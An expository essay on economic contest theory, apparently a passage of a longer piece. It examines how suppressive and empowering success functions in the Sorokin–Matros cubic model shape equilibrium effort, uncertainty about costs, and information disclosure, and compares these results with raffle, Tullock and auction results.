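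Any two distributions with the right mean and variance form an equilibrium, so the formula predicts average effort but not what a typical contest looks like. Oddly, average effort, b/a, doesn't depend on the unit cost θ, because Ben's average effort has to make Ann indifferent, whatever it costs him. If the unit cost rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at a = 4, average effort stays at 0.25 and the players' combined spending rises from 25% to 30% of the prize. In the pure-strategy range, by contrast, a higher cost always lowers effort.

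Randomised play also occurs in the standard suppressive models, but it arises differently. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, 1994) studies the Tullock contest with high values of the power r. The first-order conditions still have a symmetric solution, in which each player spends r/4 of the prize. With r = 3, each would spend three quarters of the prize and lose money on average, so either would do better by spending nothing. In the cubic contest with a = 2, by contrast, each player still expects to gain 0.25 from the tie, and for any higher a the tied solution does not exist.

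The two models also differ in how spending behaves after the breakdown. Baye and colleagues prove that expected combined spending in equilibrium never exceeds the prize in the Tullock contest, and that after the breakdown it equals the prize in the symmetric equilibrium when players can choose any amount. Combined spending therefore rises with r until it reaches the full prize at r = 2, then stays there up to the all-pay auction, whereas effort in the cubic model falls past its peak.

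In Hirshleifer's difference-form example, only one player made an effort. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, reports that with a constant unit cost and any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the gap in luck, no pure equilibrium has two active players. When no pure equilibrium exists, at least one side randomises. Under moderate suppression, the cubic contest has a pure equilibrium with both players active only because b makes each player's own returns diminish. With b = 0, no suppressive cubic contest has an equilibrium in which both players choose the same fixed effort.

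### Does suppression cause the peak?

The calculation in this subsection does not appear in the paper by Sorokin and Matros. At equal efforts, marginal effectiveness in their model is

c − 2bx + ax².

So raising a does two things. It strengthens the cross-effect between unequal efforts, and it also raises the return to effort at a tie, which is where the equilibrium lies. To find out which of these produces the peak, one can change the formula so that a has the same cross-effect but no influence on returns at a tie. The interaction term splits into two parts:

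axy(x − y) = −(a/3)(x − y)³ + (a/3)(x³ − y³).

The second part contains no product of the two efforts, so the cross-effect comes entirely from the first. Keeping only that part gives

P(x, y) = 1/2 + (x − y)(c − b(x + y)) − (a/3)(x − y)³.

Here P_xy is still 2a(x − y), and the contest is suppressive or empowering for the same values of a. But Ann's marginal effectiveness is now c − 2bx − a(x − y)², which equals c − 2bx at a tie, so the symmetric pure-equilibrium effort is (c − θ)/(2b) whatever a is.

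With b = c = 1 and θ = 0.5, each player's effort is 0.25 for every a from −3 to 12. Outside that range, a player can gain from a large deviation, either by jumping far ahead when empowerment is strong or by dropping out when suppression is strong. From a = −3 to 12, effort under the original formula rises from 0.19 to 0.5 and then falls to 0.08. The two formulas have the same cross-effects, so the cross-effect alone does not produce the peak.

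The cross-effect determines only how Ann's marginal effectiveness changes with Ben's effort, not its level. In the original formula, her marginal effectiveness against an idle rival is c − 2bx, regardless of a. As Ben's effort rises from zero to match hers, suppression adds ax² to this. In the altered formula, a doesn't affect her marginal effectiveness at a tie, but it lowers her marginal effectiveness against an idle rival to c − 2bx − ax². An economist who models stronger patents as a higher a therefore has to decide which of the two stronger patents leave unchanged. If it is her marginal effectiveness against an idle rival, stronger suppression raises effort up to a point, and if it is her marginal effectiveness at a tie, stronger suppression has no effect on effort over a wide range.

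Equilibrium effort can even fall as a rises. Suppose the formula also includes k(x³ − y³), so that marginal effectiveness at a tie is c − 2bx + (a + 3k)x². The original model has k = 0 and the altered one has k = −a/3. With k = −2a/3, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers equilibrium effort from 0.25 to 0.225.

Nor is k = 0 the natural default. The altered formula with b = 0 is the third-degree approximation to a difference-form contest near a tie, and Sorokin and Matros themselves identify a in that case with −g″(0)/2, where g is the density of the gap in luck. The raffle gives another value of k. Near a tie at e tickets each, let u and v be how far Ann and Ben depart from e. The third-degree terms in Ann's chance of winning are then

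(uv(u − v) + u³ − v³) / 16e³,

so the term that the cubic model omits is as large as the one it keeps.

The usual way to vary suppression is to change r in the Tullock contest. Marginal effectiveness at a tie is r/(4x), so a higher r strengthens suppression but also raises the return to effort between equals. Comparing effort at different values of r therefore cannot isolate the cross-effect either.

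### Where the formula breaks down

A polynomial eventually goes above 1 or below 0, so the model needs a cut-off. In the abstract for a January seminar, published by Durham University (2026), Sorokin proposed a class of "truncated polynomial" functions, named for this cut-off. The later paper treats the cut-off as a consistency requirement. It derives its main results from the formula without the cut-off, then checks when they still hold with it.

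The pure equilibria hold exactly when each player's expected payoff is at least zero, that is, when θx* ≤ 1/2. Every pure equilibrium in the table meets this condition. For randomised play, Sorokin and Matros give a sufficient condition that requires θ < c ≤ 2θ, b ≥ c²/2 and an upper limit on a, which is about 13.7 in the running example.

If suppression is strong enough, there is no randomised equilibrium in which the cut-off never applies. A player can then profit by choosing an effort slightly above the average, because when the rival draws a high effort, the cut-off raises the player's chance of winning to zero from the negative value the raw formula would give. The paper suggests the all-pay auction as a better model of such extreme contests.

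Cutting off a success function is not unusual. In the Che–Gale rule, where the gap in luck is uniform, the cut-off has a plain meaning, since a lead larger than any possible gap in luck guarantees a win. In the cubic contest it can produce a much stranger result. If Ben makes no effort and b = c = 1, Ann's chance of winning is 1/2 + x − x² for any a, where x is her effort. Her chance peaks at 0.75 when x is 0.5, falls back to 1/2 when x is 1, and reaches zero when x is about 1.37, so above that level she is certain to lose to an opponent who does nothing.

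Sorokin and Matros reply that nobody would choose such an effort, because a player could do a little less and be more likely to win. They add that too much effort sometimes backfires, as when athletes overtrain or political advertising annoys voters. The first reply is enough for equilibrium with known efforts. The second doesn't explain why the damage should be worst against an idle opponent, and the formula wasn't built from a theory of overtraining.

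The model is also static. Both players choose effort once, at the same time, so the model cannot represent a firm that watches its rival's progress and then reacts. The parameter a describes the rules and technology of a contest, so comparing two values of a means comparing two different contests rather than two stages of one race.

The model also represents a whole institution with one number, a. Strong patent enforcement and a press that depends on political favours both give a positive a, although they work through different channels. Values of a from different contests also cannot be compared directly, because the size of a depends on the unit of effort. If effort is counted in half-days instead of days, a falls to an eighth. The combination a(c − θ)/b² does not depend on the unit, and the peak in the original model occurs where it equals 1.

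Finally, the value of a determines one sign for every pair of efforts, so no value can describe a contest like that of the two salespeople chasing one big order, where the sign depends on the size of the gap.

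## How the sign changes the effect of uncertainty

A player seldom knows the other side's cost of effort, and so cannot be sure how much effort to expect. Sorokin and Matros argue that this uncertainty lowers effort in a suppressive contest and raises it in an empowering one. Their core argument, about how a player responds to an unpredictable rival, holds well beyond their model. Their conclusion about average effort holds less generally, because average effort also depends on how players respond to their own costs. The raffle, for example, is suppressive, yet uncertainty about costs raises effort in it.

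### An unpredictable rival

In the cubic model Ann's marginal effectiveness is

P_x = c − 2bx + a(2xy − y²).

Suppose she does not know Ben's effort y, only that it has mean m and variance v (the average squared distance from the mean). The average of y² is then m² + v, so her expected marginal effectiveness is

c − 2bx + a(2xm − m²) − av.

Without its last term, this expression would be her incentive if Ben were certain to supply m. His unpredictability therefore changes her incentive by −av. It lowers the return to her effort under suppression, raises it under empowerment, and does not change it in a neutral contest.

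For example, suppose b = c = 1 and Ann supplies 0.25. If a = 0.5 and Ben is certain to supply 0.25, her marginal effectiveness is 0.531. If he is instead equally likely to supply 0 or 0.5, her marginal effectiveness falls to 0.500. With a = −0.5, the same uncertainty raises it from 0.469 to 0.500.

Sorokin and Matros explain the result by noting that, under suppression, falling behind lowers the return to further effort, so players who fear falling behind invest less. This explanation leaves out the effect of getting ahead, which in the coin-toss example weakens Ann's incentive exactly as much as falling behind does. Her marginal effectiveness is 0.500 whether Ben supplies nothing or 0.5. Under suppression, her next unit of effort has the most effect when the two are level, and an unpredictable rival is less likely to be level with her.

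This reasoning applies to any two-player contest in which both players turn effort into success in the same way. The cross-effect is then zero at equal efforts. Under suppression, Ann's marginal effectiveness rises with Ben's effort until he draws level, then falls. The curve is concave (it bends downwards) near this peak, so spreading Ben's effort around parity lowers her average marginal effectiveness. Under empowerment, the curve is convex with a trough at parity, so the same spread raises the average. If Ben's effort has a small variance v, the change is about v/2 times P_xyy, the second derivative of P_x with respect to his effort. In the raffle, Ann's marginal effectiveness with 4 tickets is 0.0625 if Ben also holds 4, and averages 0.0578 if he is equally likely to hold 2 or 6.

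The effect of uncertainty can reverse when the players are far from evenly matched. In the raffle, Ann's marginal effectiveness is concave in Ben's tickets only while he holds fewer than twice as many as she does. If she holds 1 ticket and he holds 4, her marginal effectiveness is 0.160, but if he is equally likely to hold 2 or 6, it averages 0.172. An outmatched player's effort gains more effectiveness if the favourite has done little than it loses if he has done even more. So the sign of the cross-effect predicts the response to an unpredictable rival only when the players are fairly evenly matched.

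### Private costs in the cubic model

Ben's effort is unpredictable in this model because Ann doesn't know his cost. Each player's unit cost is an independent draw from the same distribution, and each player sees only their own. Ann, with cost θ, adds effort until her expected marginal effectiveness equals θ, which gives

x = (c − θ − a(m² + v)) / (2(b − am)).

Effort is a straight-line function of cost, so a player whose cost is 0.1 below average adds exactly as much effort as a player whose cost is 0.1 above average withholds. Ben follows the same rule, so m and v must be the mean and variance of the efforts that the rule produces. Write μ for the mean cost, σ² for the variance of costs, and D for b² − a(c − μ). Solving for m gives average effort:

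m = (b − √((D + √(D² + a²σ²)) / 2)) / a.

When σ = 0 and D ≥ 0, this is the earlier formula for known costs. Only the mean and variance of the cost distribution matter. Sorokin and Matros prove that, as long as every player supplies some effort, a larger σ² lowers m when a is positive, raises it when a is negative, and has no effect when a is zero.

The running example had b = c = 1 and a unit cost of 0.5. Here the cost is instead 0.146 or 0.854 with equal probability, which keeps the mean at 0.5 and gives a variance of 1/8. The last column of the table uses the altered formula from the previous section, whose interaction term is −(a/3)(x − y)³. Under that formula, when everyone's cost is 0.5, effort is 0.250 at every value of a in the table.

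| a | Everyone's cost is 0.5 | Private costs | Private costs, altered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.236 | 0.242 | 0.266 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.188 |

Under both formulas, uncertainty lowers effort in every suppressive row and raises it in the empowering one. The peak in effort, by contrast, depends on the formula, and so does the size of uncertainty's effect. For weak cross-effects, the effect is larger under the altered formula, where Ann's marginal effectiveness contains −a(x − y)², which averages to −2av over both players' efforts instead of −av. At a = 1 and a = 2, it is larger under the original formula, where strong suppression makes effort much more sensitive to costs and incentives.

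Uncertainty has little effect on average effort when the cross-effect is weak, and a large effect requires strong suppression. Even when one player's cost can be nearly six times the other's, average effort under the original formula falls by only 4% at a = 0.5 and rises by only 2% at a = −0.5.

Under strong suppression, even slight uncertainty about costs is enough to replace randomised play. At a = 3, players who know that both costs are 0.5 must randomise. If each player's cost is instead 0.499 or 0.501, and only that player knows which, the lower-cost type exerts effort of about 0.57 and the higher-cost type about 0.10. Neither type randomises, but the choice looks random to the rival, who cannot see the cost. Sorokin and Matros prove that as the uncertainty vanishes, the mean and variance of effort approach those of the randomised equilibrium.

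### Which contest draws the most effort when costs are private

When everyone's cost is known to be 0.5, effort in the running example peaks at a = 2, well inside the suppressive range. Private costs move that peak to a lower a, because an unpredictable rival reduces the incentive to exert effort by av, which increases with a. Sorokin and Matros prove that average effort is highest at a positive a if σ² is less than (c − μ)², at zero if they are equal, and at a negative a if σ² is greater. So when costs vary enough, an empowering contest draws the most effort.

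As σ² grows, the value of a at the peak rises very slightly until σ² reaches about 0.0045 times (c − μ)², falls until σ² is about 8.7 times (c − μ)², and then climbs back towards zero without reaching it. Most plausible cases are in the middle range, where it falls. In the running example, (c − μ)² is 0.25 and σ² is 0.125. The peak is still suppressive, but it has moved from a = 2 to about 0.69, and effort there is 0.257 instead of 0.500.

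Effort peaks in the empowering range only if the distribution of costs is unusual. The model requires every cost to be less than c, the effectiveness of a first unit of effort against an idle rival, so σ² can exceed (c − μ)² only if most costs lie close to c and a few lie far below it. Suppose, with b = c = 1, that a player's cost is 0.95 with probability 3/4 and 0.35 with probability 1/4. Then σ² is 0.0675 and (c − μ)² is 0.04. According to the formula, effort peaks at about a = −1.2, where it is 0.102, compared with 0.100 in a neutral contest.

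The formula for m, however, assumes that every player follows the straight-line rule, which gives high-cost players negative effort if a is large enough. Effort cannot be negative, so these players choose zero. The first unit of a player's effort has an expected marginal effectiveness of c − a(m² + v). Under empowerment this is more than c, and every cost is below c, so even the highest-cost player gains by making some effort. Under suppression it is less than c, and a player whose cost exceeds this marginal effectiveness does best to give up. Players therefore drop out only under suppression. In the running example, the high-cost player gives up once a exceeds about 1.17. For costs with a smooth distribution, Sorokin and Matros prove that such a threshold always exists, and that beyond it the share of players who give up grows with a.

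Dropping out changes where effort peaks, because the low-cost players who remain compete harder. In the running example, average effort, counting those who give up as zero, falls from 0.257 at a = 0.69 to 0.250 at a = 1.17. It then rises to 0.309 at a = 2 and 0.427 at a = 2.34, before falling again. In the contest with costs of 0.95 and 0.35, average effort is 0.140 at a = 6, compared with 0.102 at the supposed peak. Strong suppression produces the most effort in that contest, even though the variance of costs is above the theorem's threshold. Sorokin and Matros say that their single-peak result applies to contests in which everyone takes part, and they construct a smooth distribution of costs that produces two peaks. Their result that high variance favours empowerment therefore compares only contests in which nobody gives up.

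### Uncertain costs and uncertain values in the raffle

In a raffle for a prize worth 1, suppose each player's unit cost of effort is 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If neither player knows any cost, not even their own, both act as if the cost were its average, 1, and exert effort of 0.25. If each knows only their own cost, a low-cost player exerts 0.4375 and a high-cost player 0.146, for an average of 0.292. Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019), in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, prove that raffles of this kind have exactly one equilibrium.

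| What varies | Average effort, nobody informed | Average effort, each knows their own | Average spending, nobody informed | Average spending, each knows their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cost is 0.5 or 1.5, prize is worth 1 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| Prize is worth 0.5 or 1.5, unit cost is 1 | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.250 | 0.219 |

The raffle is suppressive, yet uncertainty about costs raises average effort. Against a rival known to have the same cost θ, a player supplies 1/(4θ), which is 0.5 for the low-cost type (θ = 0.5) and 0.167 for the high-cost type (θ = 1.5). When the rival could be either type, each supplies an eighth less. But 1/(4θ) is convex, so cutting the cost from 1 to 0.5 raises effort by 0.25, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowers effort by only 0.083. The efforts 0.5 and 0.167 therefore average 0.333, and after the loss of an eighth the average is 0.292, still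 above the 0.25 that each player supplies when both are known to have a cost of 1.

The curve comes from the returns to a player's own effort. In the raffle, marginal effectiveness falls steeply over the first few tickets and then flattens, so a player with cheap tickets buys many before another is no longer worth the price. In the cubic model, marginal effectiveness falls linearly, so the extra effort of low-cost players only offsets the reduced effort of high-cost players.

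The term that Sorokin and Matros leave out of their formula, k(x³ − y³), brings this curvature back. With that term included, and as long as everyone supplies some effort, averaging the condition for optimal effort over both players' costs gives

c − 2bm + (a + 3k)m² + (3k − a)v = μ.

Uncertainty about costs now raises average effort if 3k is greater than a, and lowers it if 3k is less than a. The original formula has k = 0 and the altered one has k = −a/3, so in both cases uncertainty raises average effort if a is negative and lowers it if a is positive. Near a tie the raffle has k = a, which reverses this result. So the term can be left out without changing the theorem on uncertainty only if k is small enough.

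Unlike effort, spending does not depend on a player's cost when the rival is known to have the same cost, since every type spends θ × 1/(4θ) = 1/4. Spending therefore has no curvature in cost to offset the loss of an eighth, and its average falls from 0.250 to 0.219. Average effort falls by the same amount when the value of the prize is uncertain instead of the cost. A player who values the prize at V supplies V/4 against a rival known to value it equally, and V/4 is linear in V.

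The second row of the table can also be read as a case of uncertain costs. A player who values the prize at 0.5 or 1.5 and has a unit cost of 1 behaves exactly like one who values it at 1 and has a unit cost of 2 or 2/3. Those two costs average 4/3, and uninformed players with a cost of 4/3 would supply 0.188. The equilibrium's average effort of 0.219 is therefore an increase from 0.188 if the costs are uncertain and a decrease from 0.250 if the values are. The benchmarks differ because spreading the value around a fixed mean raises the average ratio of cost to value.

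The change of benchmark also matters under empowerment. At a = −0.5 in the cubic model, with a unit cost of 0.5, effort is 0.236 when both players value the prize at 1. If each player's value is instead private and either 0.75 or 1.25, average effort falls to 0.222. Sorokin and Matros's theorem that uncertainty raises effort under empowerment therefore applies to uncertainty about costs and does not carry over to uncertainty about values.

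### What earlier work on the raffle found

Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, proved general versions of several of these results. Wasser compared raffles in which players know no costs, only their own cost, or everyone's costs. If all players have the same average cost, total effort is lowest when they know no costs, however many players there are. Under somewhat stronger conditions, total spending is at least as high when players know no costs as when they know only their own.

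For two players with costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, Wasser computed an effort of 0.250 each when nobody is informed and 0.262 each when both know their own cost. The players' combined spending falls from 50% to 47.9% of the prize. With five players the differences are larger, with effort rising from 0.160 to 0.179 each and combined spending falling from 80% to 72% of the prize. An organiser who benefits from effort and contestants who bear its cost would both prefer that the players knew their own costs.

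Wasser found no general ranking of effort between contests in which players know only their own costs and contests in which they know everyone's. When there are two possible costs, players exert more effort knowing everyone's costs if the low cost is more likely, less if the high cost is more likely, and the same if both are equally likely. With two players and evenly spread costs, effort differs only slightly between the two kinds of contest (0.2616 against 0.2622).

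Hurley and Shogren had studied uncertain values in two papers twelve years earlier. In *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information* (1998), only one player doesn't know the other's value, for example how much a rival cares about preserving a piece of land. They found that the uninformed player supplies less effort as the risk grows. In the raffle, if both players pay 1 per unit of effort and value the prize at 1, each supplies 0.25. If the rival's value is instead 0.5 or 1.5, and only the rival knows which, the uninformed player supplies 0.228. The uninformed player's own cost and value are the same in both cases, so the fall comes entirely from uncertainty about the rival's value.

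*Asymmetric information contests* (Hurley and Shogren, 1998) studies contests in which both players are uncertain about each other's value. Their behaviour depends on the risk itself and on what each believes about the other's value. Sorokin and Matros note that risk tends to reduce effort, while beliefs can raise or lower it. Hurley and Shogren also found that players with relatively low values can become more likely to win, so a model that ignores private information misjudges, in either direction, how often the prize goes to the player who values it most.

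In one numerical example, the two players' values come from different distributions with the same mean, and the players exert less effort when each knows their own value than when neither does. Wasser's ranking for costs is the opposite. Wasser showed that both rankings are correct and generalised the one for values to any two-player raffle in which the average values are equal.

Malueg and Yates (2004), in *Rent Seeking with Private Values*, traced the loss of effort to how different the two players' values are likely to be. They found that players bid less aggressively when values vary more and when the two players' values are less positively correlated. In the raffle with values of 0.5 and 1.5, average effort is 0.250 if the players always have the same value, 0.219 if their values are independent, and 0.188 if they always have opposite ones. Each player's own value varies by the same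 amount in all three cases, so this comparison isolates the effect of facing a rival with a different value.

The sign of the cross-effect is enough, without any choice of benchmark, to determine whether a player who knows their own cost exerts more effort against a rival of unknown cost or against one known to have the same cost. In the two-player raffle, Wasser proved that a player with cost θ facing a rival of unknown cost never exerts more than 1/(4θ), their effort against a known equal. The proof uses the fact that the product of the two players' chances of winning is at most 1/4, which means that effort counts most when those chances are equal.

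The same argument works in other two-player contests that are suppressive at every gap, provided that the return to effort between equals diminishes as both do more. In empowering contests it gives a minimum instead of a maximum. At a = 0.5 in the running example, both players supply more effort against a known equal than against an unknown rival. The low-cost player supplies 0.486 rather than 0.459, and the high-cost player 0.075 rather than 0.053. At a = −0.5 both supply less against a known equal, 0.389 rather than 0.399 for the low-cost player and 0.072 rather than 0.084 for the high-cost player. An experimenter could test the sign by comparing these efforts, without having to decide which average to hold fixed. Wasser's computations show that the raffle result fails with more than two players.

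### Do uneven contests draw less effort?

Uncertainty about costs or values sometimes produces mismatched players. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that theory gives no robust basis for expecting a mismatch to reduce total effort, at least in contests where everyone chooses effort once and knows how strong both players are. Economists often expect a reduction because both players cut back, as in Kirkegaard's collective discouragement effect. Drugov and Ryvkin divide the standard models into two groups, according to what happens when two equal players both become stronger.

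In one group of models, which includes the raffle with different costs or values, two equally strong players supply a different amount of effort than two equally weak players. Total effort in these models depends on an average of the two players' strengths, and the type of average varies by model. In the raffle, total effort is half the harmonic mean of the values when both unit costs are 1, and 1 divided by the sum of the costs when both players value the prize at 1. Whether unevenness lowers total effort depends on what is held fixed as the players move apart in strength.

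Two players with values and costs of 1 exert a total effort of 0.5. The total falls to 0.375 if their values become 0.5 and 1.5, but stays at 0.5 if their costs become 0.5 and 1.5 instead. It rises to 0.53 if their costs become 0.6 and 1.28, which barely changes the average of the squared costs. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in any model where total effort depends on one of the usual averages, one way of making the players unequal raises total effort and another lowers it.

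In the other group, only the comparison between the players matters, and two equal players supply the same effort whether both are strong or both are weak. Unevenness has a clearer meaning here, but its effect still varies from model to model. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament with a head start for one player, both players' marginal effectiveness is g, the density of the gap in luck, evaluated at the head start. If g has a single peak at zero, both supply less effort as the head start grows. That is also the condition for the contest to be suppressive at every gap, so suppression and the discouragement effect go together in this model.

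Drugov and Ryvkin's opening example separates them. If τ is Ann's strength relative to Ben's, her chance of winning is

P(x, y) = 1/2 + τx − y/τ.

No term contains both efforts, so the cross-effect is zero. If a player who supplies effort x pays 2x², Ann's best effort is τ/4 and Ben's is 1/(4τ), whatever the other does. Their total, (τ + 1/τ)/4, is smallest when they are equal. With τ = 1.25 Ann supplies 0.3125 and Ben 0.2, or 0.5125 together, compared with 0.5 for two equals. (Drugov and Ryvkin use a cost of x²/2. Effort is then so cheap that both players compete away the whole value of the prize, and the weaker one would rather supply nothing as soon as they differ at all. Making effort four times as expensive solves this.)

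The usual story that both players cut back also misdescribes individual players. In the example, Ann works harder and Ben less. Drugov and Ryvkin show that this is typical of models in which only relative strength matters, since for a small mismatch one player's effort generally rises by as much as the other's falls. They know of only one widely used model, apart from relabelled versions of it, in which both players cut back. Field studies of athletes competing against a superstar also give mixed results.

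A fall in total effort as contests become more uneven therefore doesn't show that the contests are suppressive, and the neutral example shows that a rise is not evidence of empowerment either. To learn the sign from effort, an economist has to follow each player separately and see how the leader and the trailer each respond when the other does more.

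## How the sign changes what disclosure does

An organiser often controls how much the players know. A research funder, for example, can tell applicants how reviewers scored their pilot work (information about their own cost), tell them who else has applied (a rival's type), or publish the progress of those who started early (effort already made). These disclosures change behaviour through different mechanisms, and results that seem to conflict often concern different kinds of disclosure.

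For example, in a raffle with two equally likely costs, telling players their own costs raises average effort, but also telling them each other's costs doesn't change it further. Letting one of two equal players see how many tickets the other has bought before buying their own changes nothing either.

Who discloses also matters. An organiser can commit to a disclosure policy before learning anything about the players, whereas a player who already knows their own type considers only whether revealing it will reduce the rival's effort.

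### Telling players their own costs

Sorokin and Matros's theorem on disclosure is about what players learn about their own costs. Players start out knowing only the distribution of costs. The organiser chooses a test, applies it to both players, and shows each player only their own result. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion, because the organiser influences behaviour only by choosing what evidence people see.

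After seeing the result, a player estimates their cost as the average cost of people who get that result. Spending is cost times effort, so this estimate is all the player needs to maximise expected payoff. The contest therefore works exactly like one in which each player's private cost equals their estimate.

A test can change how widely players' cost estimates spread but not their average, because results that make players more optimistic about their costs are offset by results that make them more pessimistic. In the cubic model, average effort depends on costs only through their mean and variance, so the test affects it only through the variance of the estimates. This variance is zero if the test reveals nothing and equals the variance of true costs if it reveals everything.

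Uncertainty about costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. Sorokin and Matros therefore conclude that an organiser who wants the most effort should reveal nothing in a suppressive contest and everything in an empowering one. In a neutral contest the test makes no difference. The table uses the running example (b = c = 1, with a cost of 0.146 or 0.854). A test that is right four times in five leaves each player with a cost estimate of 0.288 or 0.712.

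| Average effort | No test | Test right four times in five | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressive contest, a = 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
| Empowering contest, a = −0.5 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.242 |

A partly informative test always lies between the extremes, so it is never the best choice.

Sorokin and Matros prove the theorem for contests in which every possible test leaves all players willing to compete and the cut-off at 0 and 1 never applies. Under suppression, a bad test result may lead a player to give up. Setting the cut-off aside, the advice to reveal nothing holds even then. Let m and v be the mean and variance of effort, μ the mean cost, and s the average amount by which the estimates of those who give up exceed the effectiveness of their first unit of effort (counting everyone else as zero). Averaging the conditions for optimal effort over all players gives

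c − μ − 2bm + am² = av − s.

The effectiveness of a first unit is c − a(m² + v), and no estimate is above c, so each player who gives up adds at most a(m² + v) to the sum. If a share q of players give up, s is at most qa(m² + v). Only a share 1 − q of players supply any effort, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that m² is at most (1 − q)(m² + v). Together, these bounds imply that s is at most av, so the left side of the equation is never negative. The left side equals zero at the effort of uninformed players and falls as m rises towards b/a, which m cannot exceed. Informed players therefore never supply more on average than uninformed ones. If suppression is so strong that uninformed players randomise, their average effort is b/a, and the conclusion is the same.

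The theorem is more sensitive to the choice of formula. If the success function also contains the term k(x³ − y³), with 3k greater than a, the organiser of a suppressive contest should reveal everything. An organiser choosing a test therefore has to know both the sign of the cross-effect and how quickly the returns to a player's own effort diminish.

### Why auctions and raffles can disagree

The closest result outside contest theory is about auctions. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, consider a seller who decides how much each bidder learns about their own value for the item. Their main example is online advertising, where a website knows more about its visitor than the advertisers who bid to reach that visitor. (Sorokin is an author of this paper as well.)

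In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid their estimated value. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 50 or 150 with equal probability. If the seller tells them nothing, both bid 100 and the seller receives 100. If the seller tells them everything, the price is 150 when both values are high and 50 otherwise, so the seller receives 75 on average. With two bidders the price is the lower estimate, and any spread between the estimates lowers it on average, so the seller should reveal nothing.

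Information becomes worth more with more bidders, because the second-highest of many bids can be high even when the estimates differ. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the seller should tell bidders with low values exactly what their values are, and tell the others only that their values are high. The share of values revealed exactly depends on the number of bidders, not on how values are distributed. Their equation gives the lowest 25% with three bidders and the lowest 46% with four.

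All standard auction formats raise the same expected revenue in this setting, so the two-bidder result also applies to the all-pay auction, which is the extreme suppressive contest. That result is about revenue when values are uncertain, while the theorem of Sorokin and Matros is about effort when costs are uncertain, so it does not by itself show that organizers of suppressive contests should withhold information. In the raffle, as in the auction, players who learn their own value for the prize spend less on average. The raffle differs from the auction when players learn their costs, which lowers their spending but raises their effort.

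In the all-pay auction too, telling players their own costs can raise or lower effort. With two players and a prize worth 1, total effort averages 1/μ if the players know only their mean cost μ. If each knows their own cost, total effort averages the expected value of 1 divided by the larger of the two costs. When each cost is 0.75 or 1.25 with equal probability, learning it lowers each player's average effort from 0.500 to 0.467. When each cost is 0.4 or 1.6 with equal probability, learning it raises that average from 0.500 to 0.547. An organiser who wants effort can therefore gain by telling players their costs even in the most suppressive contest, provided that costs vary enough.

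Bergemann and colleagues assume that bidders initially don't know their own values, and they call this assumption substantive. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) relaxes it by letting bidders know from the start which of several ranges their value lies in. With two bidders, giving no further information is still optimal. But *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026) lets bidders verify their values at a cost, and the rule of revealing low values and pooling high ones then fails in several cases. When each value can only be high or low, it fails for any number of bidders.

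### Telling players about their rivals

Players usually know more about themselves than about each other. A chess organiser who displays ratings on the pairing board, or a grant agency that publishes its shortlist, tells them about their rivals. *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) studies this kind of disclosure in the Tullock contest, with a power r of at most 1. Each of two players knows whether they are strong (low cost) or weak (high cost). The organiser commits in advance to a rule for when to announce both types.

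If the organiser must either always announce or never announce, announcing produces more effort only when strong players are more common than weak ones. Wasser had reported this pattern from computations, and Serena proved and explained it.

The explanation depends on what a player believes about the rival's beliefs. Take the raffle with costs of 0.5 and 1.5, and suppose that three players in four are strong. When a strong player meets a weak one and both know it, the strong player supplies 0.375 and the weak one 0.125. If neither knows, the strong player expects an even contest and supplies 0.460. The weak player anticipates this and supplies 0.126, because efforts are substitutes for the player behind. That is less than the weak player's average of 0.135 when the organiser always announces the players' costs.

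If only one player in four is strong, the mistaken belief helps the organiser. A weak player usually expects an equal, and supplies effort of 0.158 even against a strong rival. The strong player anticipates this and works harder, because efforts are complements for the player ahead, supplying 0.422 compared with an average of 0.406 when the organiser always announces.

Serena proves that when an organiser can make the announcement depend on the types, the best rule is to announce them only when both players are strong, whatever the proportion of strong players. Strong players then always know whom they face, because a strong player who hears nothing can infer that the rival is weak. Weak players never hear an announcement, so they never learn the rival's type. This avoids the harmful belief, in which a strong player overestimates a weak rival, while weak players still supply extra effort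 in the hope that the contest is even. The worst rule is to announce the types only when both players are weak.

| Average effort per player in the raffle | One in four strong | Half strong | Three in four strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce only strong pairs | 0.226 | 0.299 | 0.389 |
| Always announce | 0.219 | 0.292 | 0.385 |
| Never announce | 0.224 | 0.292 | 0.376 |
| Announce only weak pairs | 0.214 | 0.277 | 0.365 |

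The best rule beats the better of the two simple ones by at most 3% in these examples. It also requires the organiser to commit to it before seeing the types. Serena shows that an organiser who decides after seeing them would always announce an even contest, because a player works hardest against a known equal. Players would then infer a mismatch from silence, so they would always learn each other's types.

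A funder who wants the stronger applicant to win should announce types when strong players are rare, whereas one who wants effort should conceal them. If one player in four is strong, a strong player beats a weak one with probability 0.75 when both know the types, but only 0.73 when neither does. Serena notes that concealment always beats full disclosure in all-pay auctions, so the proportion of strong players matters only in some suppressive contests.

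The cubic model suggests that the advice about disclosure stays the same under empowerment, unlike the advice about own costs, though Serena studies only the suppressive case. In an empowering contest, a strong player works less against an equal than against a weak rival, so a strong player who wrongly expects an even contest does too little, rather than too much as under suppression. Efforts are now complements for the weak player, who responds by doing less too. Because both effects reverse, concealment still discourages weak players when strong ones are common.

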